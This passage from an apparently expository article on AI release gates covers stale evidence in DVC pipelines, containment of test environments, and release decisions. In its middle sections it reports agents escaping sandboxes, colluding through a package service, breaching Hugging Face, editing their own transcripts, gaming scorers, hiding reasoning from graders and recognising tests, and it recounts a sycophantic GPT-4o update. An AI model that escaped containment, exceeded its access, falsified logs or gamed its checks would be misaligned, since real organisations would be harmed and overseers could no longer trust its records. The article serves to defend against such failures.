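Here π is the digest of the policy and M(r) is the set of checks the policy requires at that risk level. The definition does not allow waivers, in which someone accepts a missing or failed check. A team might try to avoid some checks by understating the system's risk level. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla prevent this by making the risk classification a required check. That check's record contains the digest of the context, so a different risk level makes the record invalid.

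The definition also leaves out the planner, the software that decides which checks to rerun after a change. Many pipelines release a version once every scheduled check has passed, so if a bug makes the planner skip the disclosure test, they release the agent without running that test. A gate that follows the definition holds the agent because there is no valid record for the test.

The definition still has a weakness when test results are random. It requires one valid pass and does not count failures, so an engineer could repeat the disclosure test until the agent passes and present only that run. The shop can prevent this by storing every result in a log that nobody can delete entries from and having the gate count failures. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla recommend storing evidence in such a log. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a public one called Rekor, which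 records each signing of a model.

### When reuse gives the same decision as a full rerun

Let D(k) be the declared inputs of check k, and let D*(k) be all the inputs that can actually change its verdict. The declaration is sound if nothing is missing from it:

D*(k) ⊆ D(k).

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla show that, if four conditions hold, reusing valid records leads to the same release decision as rerunning every check. The declaration must be sound for every required check. Every declared input must have a digest, or the policy must define which differences don't matter. The verdict must depend only on the declared inputs, or both approaches must use the same statistical rule. The gate must apply the definition of an admissible candidate correctly.

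A check without a valid record runs in either case. If a check has a valid record, its declared inputs have not changed, and because the declaration is sound, nothing else that affects the verdict has changed either. Running the check again would therefore give the same verdict.

The conclusion holds only approximately for random behaviour. A second run of the 299-attack test would reject an agent with a disclosure rate of 0.1 percent about one time in four, even though nothing has changed. Reusing the earlier result and repeating the test apply the same standard here, but they can lead to different decisions about the same agent.

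Soundness is the hardest of the four conditions to establish. Suppose the shop keeps its main prompt in one file and advice on wording in another, tone.txt, and the agent loads both when it starts. No check's declared inputs include tone.txt. An employee adds a sentence to it: "If customers seem unsure, describe a similar case." The model, which the shop fine-tuned on past conversations, now sometimes answers with another customer's name and address, and its disclosure rate under attack rises from 0.1 to 3 percent. A new test of 299 attacks would almost certainly reveal this, since an agent with that rate passes only about once in 9,000 tries. But the digests of all the declared inputs are unchanged, so the old record still meets all six conditions and the gate releases the agent.

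As a safeguard, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's planner reruns every required check when a changed file belongs to the candidate but no check has declared it. This helps only if tone.txt is on the candidate's list of files and no check declares it. If the shop adds tone.txt to the inputs of the politeness check, the planner reruns that check after the edit but reuses the old disclosure result.

### Nine ways to mislead a gate

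Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built a gate that applies the six conditions and compared it with two simpler ones. One, the planner-trusting gate, releases a candidate when every scheduled check has passed. The other, the signature-only gate, looks for a signed pass for every required check and confirms that the candidate names the current policy, but does not check who signed the record or which version the record describes. They tried nine manipulations or faults that should each stop a release.

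| Manipulation or fault | Planner-trusting gate | Signature-only gate | Full gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner skips a check whose data changed | Released | Released | Held |
| Evidence comes from another deployment | Released | Released | Held |
| Someone changes a failure to a pass after signing | Released | Held | Held |
| Model's own developers sign its test result | Released | Released | Held |
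| Evidence has expired | Held | Released | Held |
| Policy changed after the tests | Released | Held | Held |
| High-risk system declared as low-risk | Released | Released | Held |
| Required check never ran | Released | Held | Held |
| An undeclared input changed | Released | Released | Released |

The full gate held eight of the nine, the signature-only gate held three, and the planner-trusting gate held one. The planner-trusting gate held the candidate with expired evidence only because the planner detected the expiry and reran the check, which then failed. All three gates correctly released two candidates with legitimately reused evidence and held one that had genuinely failed a check.

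The full gate's result is unsurprising, because the same people designed the gate and the nine scenarios, most of which break a condition the gate checks. The comparison is more informative about the simpler gates. A pipeline that carefully verifies signatures can still release a candidate based on a genuine test result for another version.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also assume that nobody has stolen a signing key, that the gate and the policy are protected, and that authorised testers report what they measured. If an authorised tester signs a pass without running the test, the record still meets all six conditions. In-toto offers partial protection because a layout can require several parties to carry out the same step and agree on the result. The shop could have two teams run the disclosure test separately, but it would need to decide in advance what to do if their results differ by chance.

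### Stale results in 714 public pipelines

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined how often declarations are incomplete in public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), a tool for running machine-learning pipelines. A DVC project has a file that lists the stages of its pipeline, such as preparing data, training and evaluation, with the declared inputs of each. DVC reruns a stage only if its definition or a declared input has changed, and otherwise reuses the old output. The researchers treated each stage as a check and its output as the evidence.

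The study examined 38,083 commits (saved changes) in 714 projects. For each commit, it compared the stages DVC would rerun with the stages whose code or settings had changed. To find the code each stage uses, a program started from the stage's script and followed its imports, the lines that load other code files. The program also searched for settings files named in the code and ignored changes to comments and formatting.

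DVC's rule avoided 83.4 percent of stage runs. But in 3.3 percent of commits, it reused at least one stale result, meaning the output of a stage whose code or settings had changed without DVC detecting it. 218 projects, or 31 percent, had at least one such commit. The researchers then ran their own gate on the projects' histories. It processed 1,237 commits in which they had found a stale result, and it released all of them.

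Incomplete declarations were much more common than stale results. In the latest versions of the projects, 54 percent of the 3,969 stages that run Python code left at least one of the project's own code files out of their declarations, and 6 percent did not declare the script they run. This usually does no harm, because the undeclared file rarely changes unless a declared file changes too, so developers may not notice the gap for years.

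A changed file does not always change the result, so the researchers examined 40 randomly chosen cases by hand. In 36 of them, the stage did depend on an undeclared file. The change had plausibly altered the output in 14 of those and was harmless in the other 22, for example because it added a function that nothing used yet. The remaining four cases were errors by the analysis program. If the sample is typical, about 1.2 percent of all commits reused a result that was probably wrong. With only 40 cases, the share of cases with a consequential change could be anywhere from 22 to 50 percent, or 0.7 to 1.7 percent of all commits.

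One of the 14 consequential changes rewrote the system prompt for language-model agents in a benchmark. The pipeline would have reused the old prompt's scores for agents running with the new one, as in the tone.txt example.

Evaluation results, which a release gate relies on, were the most likely to be stale. Of the evaluation results that DVC reused, 4.9 percent were stale, compared with 2.8 percent for training and 2.0 percent for data preparation. Evaluation made up 15 percent of all stages but 29 percent of the stale results.

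These figures come from public projects, many of them probably coursework or personal experiments. Only 22 of the 714 had at least five stars on GitHub, a rough sign of outside interest. Companies may declare their inputs more carefully, or less. Most commits are also not proposed releases. The program missed data stored elsewhere and files that the code finds only while running, so the true share of stale results could be higher than 3.3 percent.

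Rerunning the affected stages would have been the most direct test, but it rarely worked. The researchers tried it on 40 cases, and only three gave the same output twice for the old version and also ran for the new one. The output changed between versions in one of the three, a project that predicts which customers will leave. Someone had added 13 items to an undeclared settings file, and DVC would have reused the old training table. Four other cases gave different outputs when the researchers ran the same version twice, and most of the rest did not run at all. The estimate of how many stale results were wrong therefore depends mainly on people's reading of the code.

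### The Cook County valuation pipeline

The Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois publishes the pipeline that produces its initial assessed values for homes. One stage calculates statistics on how uniform the assessments are and whether cheap and expensive homes are assessed alike. Until August 2024, the pipeline declared each stage's data and settings but not the scripts it runs.

In January 2024, the office corrected one line in the evaluation script. The line should have kept estimated values from falling below 1 before the statistics were calculated, but it kept them from rising above 1 instead. Because the script was not a declared input, DVC would have reused the old statistics after the correction, and a gate that checks declared inputs would have accepted them.

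Mukhopadhyay and Nalla found stale results in 83 of the 264 commits before August 2024, including 50 cases in the evaluation stage. The office then added the scripts to the declared inputs, and the next 141 commits had no stale results. The office's fix shows that the gap in the declared inputs was real. The later absence of stale results is weaker evidence, because the analysis stops reporting a script once it is declared. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also inferred from the project's history what DVC would have reused, and did not show that the office relied on outdated statistics.

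### Finding the missing inputs

DVC users can get a more complete declaration by having a program add the imported code automatically. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla compared this with several other rules. They report stale results caused by code and settings separately from those that include changes to the software environment, such as a new library version.

| Rule | Stage runs carried out | Commits with stale results (code and settings) | Including the environment |
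|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Use the declared inputs | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Add imported code | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Add imported code and the environment | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Run everything if an undeclared file changes | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Adding imported code to the declarations cut stale results from 3.3 to 0.4 percent of commits and required only 1.8 percentage points more stage runs. Some of this improvement follows from the method, because the same import analysis was used to find the stale results and to repair the declarations. Both stale-result figures omit any file that the analysis misses. The last column assumes that any change to the environment could affect any Python stage. This is cautious, since many library updates change nothing that a given stage uses.

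Another approach is to rerun a random sample of the reused checks and compare the new results with the old. If the shop reruns a share ρ of them, an undeclared input that affects n releases goes unnoticed with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ, provided that each rerun would reveal it. At 10 percent, the chance of missing it in ten releases is 35 percent. In the DVC projects, rerunning 10 percent of reused stages and declaring each undeclared file this revealed would have reduced the number of commits with stale results by at most 22 percent, because developers kept adding new files. Switching to automatic declarations after the first discovery would have reduced the number by up to 55 percent, and using them from the start would have reduced it by 87 percent.

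Import analysis is not enough for the refund agent. The researchers' program looked for code and for settings files in a few common formats, so it would have missed tone.txt, a plain text file. The shop could instead record every file the agent opens during a test. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla suggest combining such records with import analysis.

For tests of the model's behaviour, it is simpler to declare the whole candidate as an input, using its root hash. Any sentence in the prompt might affect any reply, and Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a prompt also contains unstated assumptions about the model it was written for. The shop would then rerun all its behaviour tests after every change to the agent. It would save work mainly on narrower checks, such as the test that the refund tool rejects a $150 refund without approval, which depends on a small amount of code and not on the prompt.

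A root hash covers only the files on the list, so the shop should also run its tests on a clean machine that contains only those files. If tone.txt is missing from the list, the agent will fail to load it, which reveals the omission. Omissions like this caused some of the failed reruns of the DVC projects. Five stopped because a file was missing, and five because a software package was missing.

None of this works for a model the supplier runs on its own computers, because the shop has no weights to hash. The shop can record the version name, but the supplier may change the model behind that name, and the shop can't go back to the old one. The digests in the old test records would still match after such a change. Of the six conditions, only the expiry date would eventually force the shop to test the agent again, so results for such a model should expire quickly. The shop also has to check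 separately whether the supplier is still serving the model it tested.

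## Keeping training and test environments from spoiling the results

A test record can name the right version and carry a valid signature, yet still mislead because something went wrong during the test. The agent may have looked up the answers or altered the log, or it may have recognised the test and behaved better than usual. It may even have left the test environment and done real damage. A pipeline therefore needs invariants for a model's surroundings as well as for the model:

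- The environment has no unapproved route to real systems.
- The training data contains no test answers.
- The graders that score a model during training do not see its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers.
- The log is complete, and the model cannot change it.
- The model recognises no more than a set share of its tests.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to break in and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, where agents could still install software packages from a shared internal service.

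According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training started leaving notes for each other on the package service in May, and by May 26 some had used it to reach the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a test run, but the staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On July 5, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access to the service. They rebuilt it, and cyber tests resumed on July 7.

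A day later, agents got out again through a different, previously unknown flaw. Between July 11 and 13, they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and linked it to the attack the next day. As Axios points out in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.

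METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

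OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to find the solutions online, but METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had found a way to generate the flags, but they believed that the scorer also checked how they had obtained them. METR understands that OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had. If METR is right, removing every answer file from the internet would not have prevented the attack.

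METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact the report, although METR states that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

Faulty tasks made matters worse. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 went unsolved in all of OpenAI's many attempts, and some of those were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. A developer can avoid faulty tasks by including a task only after someone has solved it in the intended way. If one of the shop's scenarios demands a refund for an order missing from the test records, and the agent earns credit only for a completed refund, it has a reason to look for routes the shop never intended.

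### An open connection at Anthropic

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents happened in April. Anthropic's prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the test environment had left the connection open.

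In four of the runs, the model Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, then concluded that the target was real and ended its attack.

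Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, partly because its own prompt had misinformed the models. That reasonably describes how the attacks began, but it does not explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that the system was real. Anthropic also concedes that Mythos 5 went to lengths that were not ideal. It warns against reading much into the fact that the newest model stopped, since three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

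### Looking for ways out

The simplest check of containment is a network probe. Before each run, a program inside the environment tries to reach a list of outside addresses, and the pipeline cancels the run if any attempt succeeds. Such a probe would probably have caught Anthropic's open connection before any model used it. Anthropic says that validating the access paths beforehand would have helped. To test the probe, engineers can open a connection on purpose and confirm that the pipeline cancels the run.

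OpenAI's environment could have passed such a probe because the agents could reach the internet through another service. The shop might make a similar mistake by letting its test copy share an email service with the real shop, which would let the agent under test write to real people. Engineers therefore have to list every service that the environment can reach, then everything those services can reach, and so on. Like Spera's calculation for combinations of tools, this method finds only connections that somebody has entered.

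Developers need someone to attack the environment to find unknown flaws, and OpenAI now uses its own models for this. After the July incident, it kept a few connections for measurements, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the attacking agents found weaknesses in almost all of the remaining services. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the agents also escaped from virtual machines, which separate a program from the computer it runs on, and found a way to communicate through shared hardware. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws or tightened its monitoring.

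If the attackers find nothing, the environment may still be exploitable, because a model that is weaker than the candidate or has less time may miss a route that the candidate later finds. The attack also has to be repeated, because the environment keeps changing. In OpenAI's words, "It is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once."

A second barrier helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose each of two barriers has a 1 percent chance of failing during a run. If the failures are independent, both fail in one run out of 10,000. If both barriers depend on the same faulty service, the chance of both failing is still close to 1 percent. OpenAI is therefore adding one layer of network controls around each sandbox and a separate one around the whole cluster.

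### Test answers in the training data

A model trained on a test's answers can pass without the ability the test is meant to measure. The shop runs this risk because it uses past conversations both to fine-tune its model and to write test cases. It should divide the conversations into training and test sets before anyone uses them, and keep all of one customer's messages in the same set. When a complaint becomes a new test, engineers have to keep it out of later training data.

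A program can search the training data for long runs of words that also occur in the tests. This finds copies but not rewordings or translations. Testers can also put a unique, meaningless string into every test file. If the model can complete the string, the files were probably in its training data, although a model that cannot complete it may still have learned the answers.

Comparing results on old and new tests does not require access to the training data, so the shop can also do it with a supplier's model. Suppose the agent passes 95 percent of the old tests and 80 percent of newly written ones. Either it has learned the old answers or the new tests are harder. The shop can check which by giving both sets to a model trained before either existed. If that model does equally well on both, the tests are probably of similar difficulty.

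A flawed training environment can do the same damage as leaked answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing it. The agent got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a good score, so training reinforced the copying. The research model that drove most of the Hugging Face attack had also trained while agents could use the improvised message board and reach the internet. Closing a route afterwards does not remove what the model learned from using it, so the training environment needs the same checks as the test environment.

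### When cheating changes the score

Even when testers detect cheating, they have to decide how to count it. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 50 are honest successes, 20 are successes by cheating and 30 are failures. Its success rate is 50 percent if cheating counts as failure and 70 percent if it counts as success. If the testers discard the 20 runs, the rate is 50 out of 80, or 62.5 percent. But if the agent cheats mainly on hard tasks, discarding those runs makes the test easier.

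METR met this problem in June 2026 when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face incident. A time horizon is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Sol's time horizon was 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating, and METR did not consider the figures robust. If a developer required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 24 hours, Sol would need them under two of the three scoring rules. A developer should therefore choose the scoring rule before the test and list it among the check's declared inputs.

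### Graders that do not see the reasoning

Chains of thought are useful evidence because models often write down what they are about to do. OpenAI found that its models were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the scorer. Its researchers also searched old chains of thought and found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had both increased over the training runs behind the incident. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed about the same, but serious cases had risen sharply.

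Training can make a model's chain of thought useless as evidence of cheating. If a grader reads "I'll copy the answer from the other file" in the reasoning and lowers the score, the model can raise its score either by no longer copying or by copying without writing about it. Training rewards both, so it may produce a model that still cheats but whose chain of thought no longer reveals it. It is safer to let graders see only the actions and the final answer during reinforcement learning. Separate monitors may read the reasoning and alert people, as long as their findings do not affect the score.

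Developers can check this separation with a metamorphic relation. They take one attempt and replace its reasoning with a different text, leaving the actions and answer unchanged. The score must not change by more than it does when the grader scores the same attempt twice. A more direct test is to insert a unique string into the reasoning of a trial run and check that it appears nowhere in what the grader received. This test has to cover every grader, since one misconfigured grader is enough to put pressure on the reasoning.

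Even when every grader passes, engineers who train ten versions and keep the one whose reasoning triggers the fewest alerts may still be selecting the version that conceals the most. They can reduce this risk by also comparing what the versions did.

### Logs that the model cannot change

Every check of a model's behaviour depends on an accurate record, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to falsify theirs. METR reports that they researched ways to edit or delete their own transcripts because they believed the scorer would read them. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, some entries showed a different command from the one the agent had run, though always on a small scale. OpenAI acknowledges the attempts but writes that none of those it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see.

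The two statements may refer to different records, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The disagreement matters for a release gate because a falsified transcript could make a forbidden action look harmless. The shop can guard against this by keeping separate refund-tool and network logs outside the agent's environment and comparing them with the transcript. If the transcript shows only an order lookup but the refund tool logged a payment, the run is invalid.

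A log can also be incomplete. If every entry contains a number and the digest of the entry before it, a missing or edited entry breaks the chain. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute all the digests, so the log also needs storage that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. To test this, engineers can delete an entry from a copy of the log, or substitute one command for another, and confirm that the gate rejects the copy.

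People or programs then have to read the logs, and small samples are likely to miss rare events. If Anthropic had read a random 1 percent of its 141,006 runs, it would have had about a 6 percent chance of including any of the six bad ones (1 − 0.99^6). Its full review found them within two days, but this was about three months after the earliest incidents.

### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI have found that models' awareness of being tested is rising.

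The effect on a measured failure rate is easy to work out in the worst case. Let *a* be the share of tests that the agent recognises, and p its failure rate when it does not recognise a test. If it never fails in a recognised test, the measured rate is

(1 − a)p.

If the agent recognises 20 percent of the attacks in the shop's disclosure test, the error is the same as if a grader missed 20 percent of disclosures. If it recognises 60 percent, a measured rate of 1 percent means a true rate of 2.5 percent. A limit on *a* keeps this error small, provided that the agent doesn't mainly recognise the kinds of attack it would otherwise fail on.

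Testers usually estimate *a* by counting how often the chain of thought mentions a test. This gives a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without writing about it. The count also depends on keeping graders away from the reasoning, because training a model not to mention tests lowers the count without stopping the recognition. Testers can also mix test conversations with real ones and ask the model to tell them apart. The tests are realistic if it does no better than chance and need work otherwise, although a model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted.

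Anthropic's incidents show the opposite danger, that believing it is in a test can make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package would be a real attack if it were on the real internet, then wrongly convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The shop's prompt should therefore state which systems the agent may use, in the same words during tests and in operation, so that the agent can stay within bounds without guessing whether it is in a test. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly said which systems were out of scope.

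### OpenAI's rules since the incident

OpenAI changed its rules for training environments several times between August and November 2026. Some of the changes describe what the company does, and others began as recommendations.

| Rule | Announced | Status, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff pause a run if they cannot dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes | August | In force for training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as Sol |
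| Risky code runs in virtual machines behind two layers of network controls | August | Being introduced |
| Graders cannot read the chain of thought | September | Proposal |
| Too much test awareness blocks further steps | September | Proposal |
| Transcripts go into write-once storage | September | Proposal |
| A run pauses automatically if nobody responds to an alert | September | Proposal |
| Frontier models train without live internet access | October | In force |
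| A central service can stop any research run within 35 seconds | November | In force |

Under the August rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors surface a concern. If the alert is about a likely breach of a critical boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Up to an hour can therefore pass between the concern and the pause. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the monitors look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity and pass them to automated investigators. In August, many training and test runs were still on hold because their environments did not meet the new standard.

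OpenAI replayed the July incident with the new monitors. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. That would have left enough time to stop the run. But OpenAI already knew the incident in detail, so the replay was like a seeded-fault test in which the tester has seen where the fault is. The replay also tested only the alert, not how staff would respond to it. On June 27, staff let the run continue even though the alert had worked.

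An incident on September 20 was a better test of the monitoring because nobody had planned it. Containment failed again when a model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach an outside chatbot. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until October 1.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their outputs, although the share varies widely between kinds of work. The total cost is unknown because, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes, the company did not say how much of its computing it monitors.

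The September proposals cover most of the invariants in this section. The Indian Express reports that, besides the rules in the table, OpenAI recommends cleaning the training tasks with AI agents and human reviewers, and adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment. Under the rule on chains of thought, those graders would have to detect exploits from the model's actions alone. OpenAI calls the guidelines its current thinking and expects them to change. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the company had begun to put them into practice, but doesn't give its progress on each one.

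In October, OpenAI replaced the live internet in frontier training with a stored collection of web pages. This removes the most dangerous route, but the collection can contain test answers, so it needs the same searches as the training data. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, confirms the rule and describes continuous attacks on the environment by the company's strongest models. It also requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development. These accounts all come from OpenAI, and METR's investigation did not cover the planned remedies.

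The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, OpenAI's central stopping service, which works like a release gate for every output. The software running a model must get permission from the service before it produces an answer. Because the software stores each permission for a short time, a stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect. Control Room fails closed, so if it breaks down, it blocks all requests until it recovers. In November it applied to research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. The company also searches continually for models running outside the system, since Control Room cannot stop a run that doesn't request permission.

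## How test results become a release decision

Suppose a new version of the refund agent has finished its tests in a sound environment. It disclosed no customer data in 299 attacks, and its refund tool rejected the trial payment of $150. But one test crashed halfway, the politeness score fell slightly, and an employee who read fifty refusals found them evasive but couldn't say why. The shop now has to decide whether to release the new version. This is much easier if it has already agreed how each result affects the decision and who makes it.

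### Blocking and informing checks

A failed blocking check holds the candidate, while an informing check only gives people something to consider. The shop would make the disclosure test blocking and might make average reply length informing. It shouldn't make every check blocking, because each blocking check adds false alarms. But people in a hurry can ignore an informing check, so the shop should require a named employee to answer every unusual result in writing. The gate can check that an answer exists, but not whether it makes sense.

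OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked new models in spring 2025. The tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Tests for hallucination (invented facts) and deception mostly served to track progress. Other test sets measured mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff also talked to each new model, in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their ratings, preferences and usage.

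### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, with a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

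| Check | Role at the time | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | Blocking | No failure reported |
| Offline tests of ability and behaviour | Informing | Generally good |
| A/B test | Informing | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | Informing | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | Did not exist | – |

The testers had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's misgivings were reason enough to hold an update with good figures. It launched the update because users in the trial had liked it.

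The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

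The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then used the same kind of rating to judge the result. It acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, so that bias could raise both the training reward and the test score.

The lack of a sycophancy test is harder to excuse, because OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company was also researching emotional reliance on its models but had not made that work part of the release process. Checking each clause of the Model Spec for a matching release test would have revealed the gap.

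OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is indirect measurements or testers' impressions, and even if A/B results are good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned to let users who want to give direct feedback try some releases early.

It is hard to justify blocking a release on a tester's impression alone. OpenAI does not report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, and if they felt uneasy about all of them, blocking a release whenever a tester feels uneasy would stop every release. The developer could instead delay a candidate for three days when a tester has a concern, while the tester and an engineer try to turn that concern into a test. In April 2025, for instance, they could have shown the same bad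 business plan to the old and new versions and counted how often each praised it.

### Setting the limits before the results are in

Suppose the shop requires an agent to disclose no data in 299 attacks, and the agent discloses data twice. Passing it because two in 299 is only 0.67 percent, below the 1 percent limit, would weaken the test. An agent with a true disclosure rate of 1 percent has at most two disclosures in about 42 percent of such tests, so the new rule would release it that often, compared with 5 percent of the time under the old rule.

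An honest engineer could make this proposal, because people who want to release a candidate can usually find some reading of the results under which it passes. The shop can prevent this by writing down the limit, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the allowed exclusions before the test, and recording the document's digest in the evidence record. The manager who answers for customer data should set the disclosure limit, with advice from someone who understands the statistics. The engineers who built the agent can say what is feasible, but they should not choose the limit.

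A limit set before testing can still change. If the shop's best employees would fail the politeness check, the limit is wrong and the shop should correct it. The new limit should apply starting with the next candidate, and to the current one only after a fresh test.

*SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) plans a comparison of models on the same principle, using 600 adversarial requests and 600 matched harmless ones. Researchers would use 40 percent of the cases to find the models that seem most and least dangerous. They would keep the other 60 percent locked until they had fixed and hashed the pair of models, the exclusions, the scoring and the analysis code. Otherwise, they would pick the pair partly because of the models' luck in the first test and then count the same luck as evidence of a difference.

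### Inconclusive results

A test is inconclusive if it crashes, if the graders disagree, or if the measured rate is too close to the limit, given the number of attempts, to tell whether the candidate meets it. Under a fail-closed rule, any of these puts the candidate on hold, and the developer then has to decide what to do next.

In a smaller experiment, Eslamimehr sent 84 requests to each of ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of the 840 calls, 46 ended in errors. Model graders failed so often that only 375 of the 794 replies, or 47 percent, received a verdict. Eslamimehr did not count the errors as refusals or fill in the missing verdicts. For two of the models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the remaining verdicts did not cover every kind of risk, so he reported no overall score for either model.

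Dropping the missing cases can hide a failure. Suppose the shop runs 299 attacks and gets 290 clean results and nine without a verdict. If it drops the nine, the upper limit on the failure rate is still just over 1 percent, but if all nine were disclosures, the measured rate would be 3 percent. The nine may well differ from the others, because long conversations crash the grader more often and may also give attackers more chances. An employee should therefore read the nine conversations. If the test software lost them altogether, the shop can repeat the whole test, provided it decided beforehand how many repeats to allow.

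### Waivers

A shop may sometimes need to release a candidate despite a failed or missing check, although such a candidate would not be admissible under Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's definition. Suppose the live agent has started giving customers the wrong address for returns. Engineers have a corrected version, but the grader that scores politeness is out of service. Waiving the politeness check makes sense because a wrong address does more harm than a curt reply. The corrected version should still have to pass the disclosure test, however urgent the correction.

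The shop can decide in advance which checks nobody may waive. A waiver for any other check should name the candidate, the check, the reason, an expiry date and a substitute check, such as having an employee read fifty replies. Someone outside the team that built the candidate should sign it. If the shop waives the same check for three releases in a row, that check is no longer blocking releases.

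OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Outsiders can verify the announcement, but they have to rely on OpenAI's judgment for most of the rest. The rule also weakens the case for setting requirements in advance, since a company most wants to relax them when a competitor launches.

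### A signed manifest

SAGE, the design that Eslamimehr's paper presents, puts the whole release decision into one signed file, the manifest. The manifest contains a digest of the model, prompt, tools and routing, the measured risks and their limits, the open findings, the accepted risks and an expiry date. Independent approvers for security and safety sign its digest. A candidate may be released at time t only if all of the following hold:

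- The signatures are valid and t is earlier than the expiry date.
- The list O of unresolved blocking findings is empty.
- Access controls, monitoring, rollback, security and approval are all marked as ready.
- In every risk domain d, such as cyberattacks or fraud, the measured risk q_d is no greater than its limit β_d.

If any condition fails, the candidate stays offline. A material change to the candidate cancels the approval, and the new version needs new tests and signatures. The software that runs the gate can restrict a live system or restore an approved version, but it cannot approve its own releases or change the limits.

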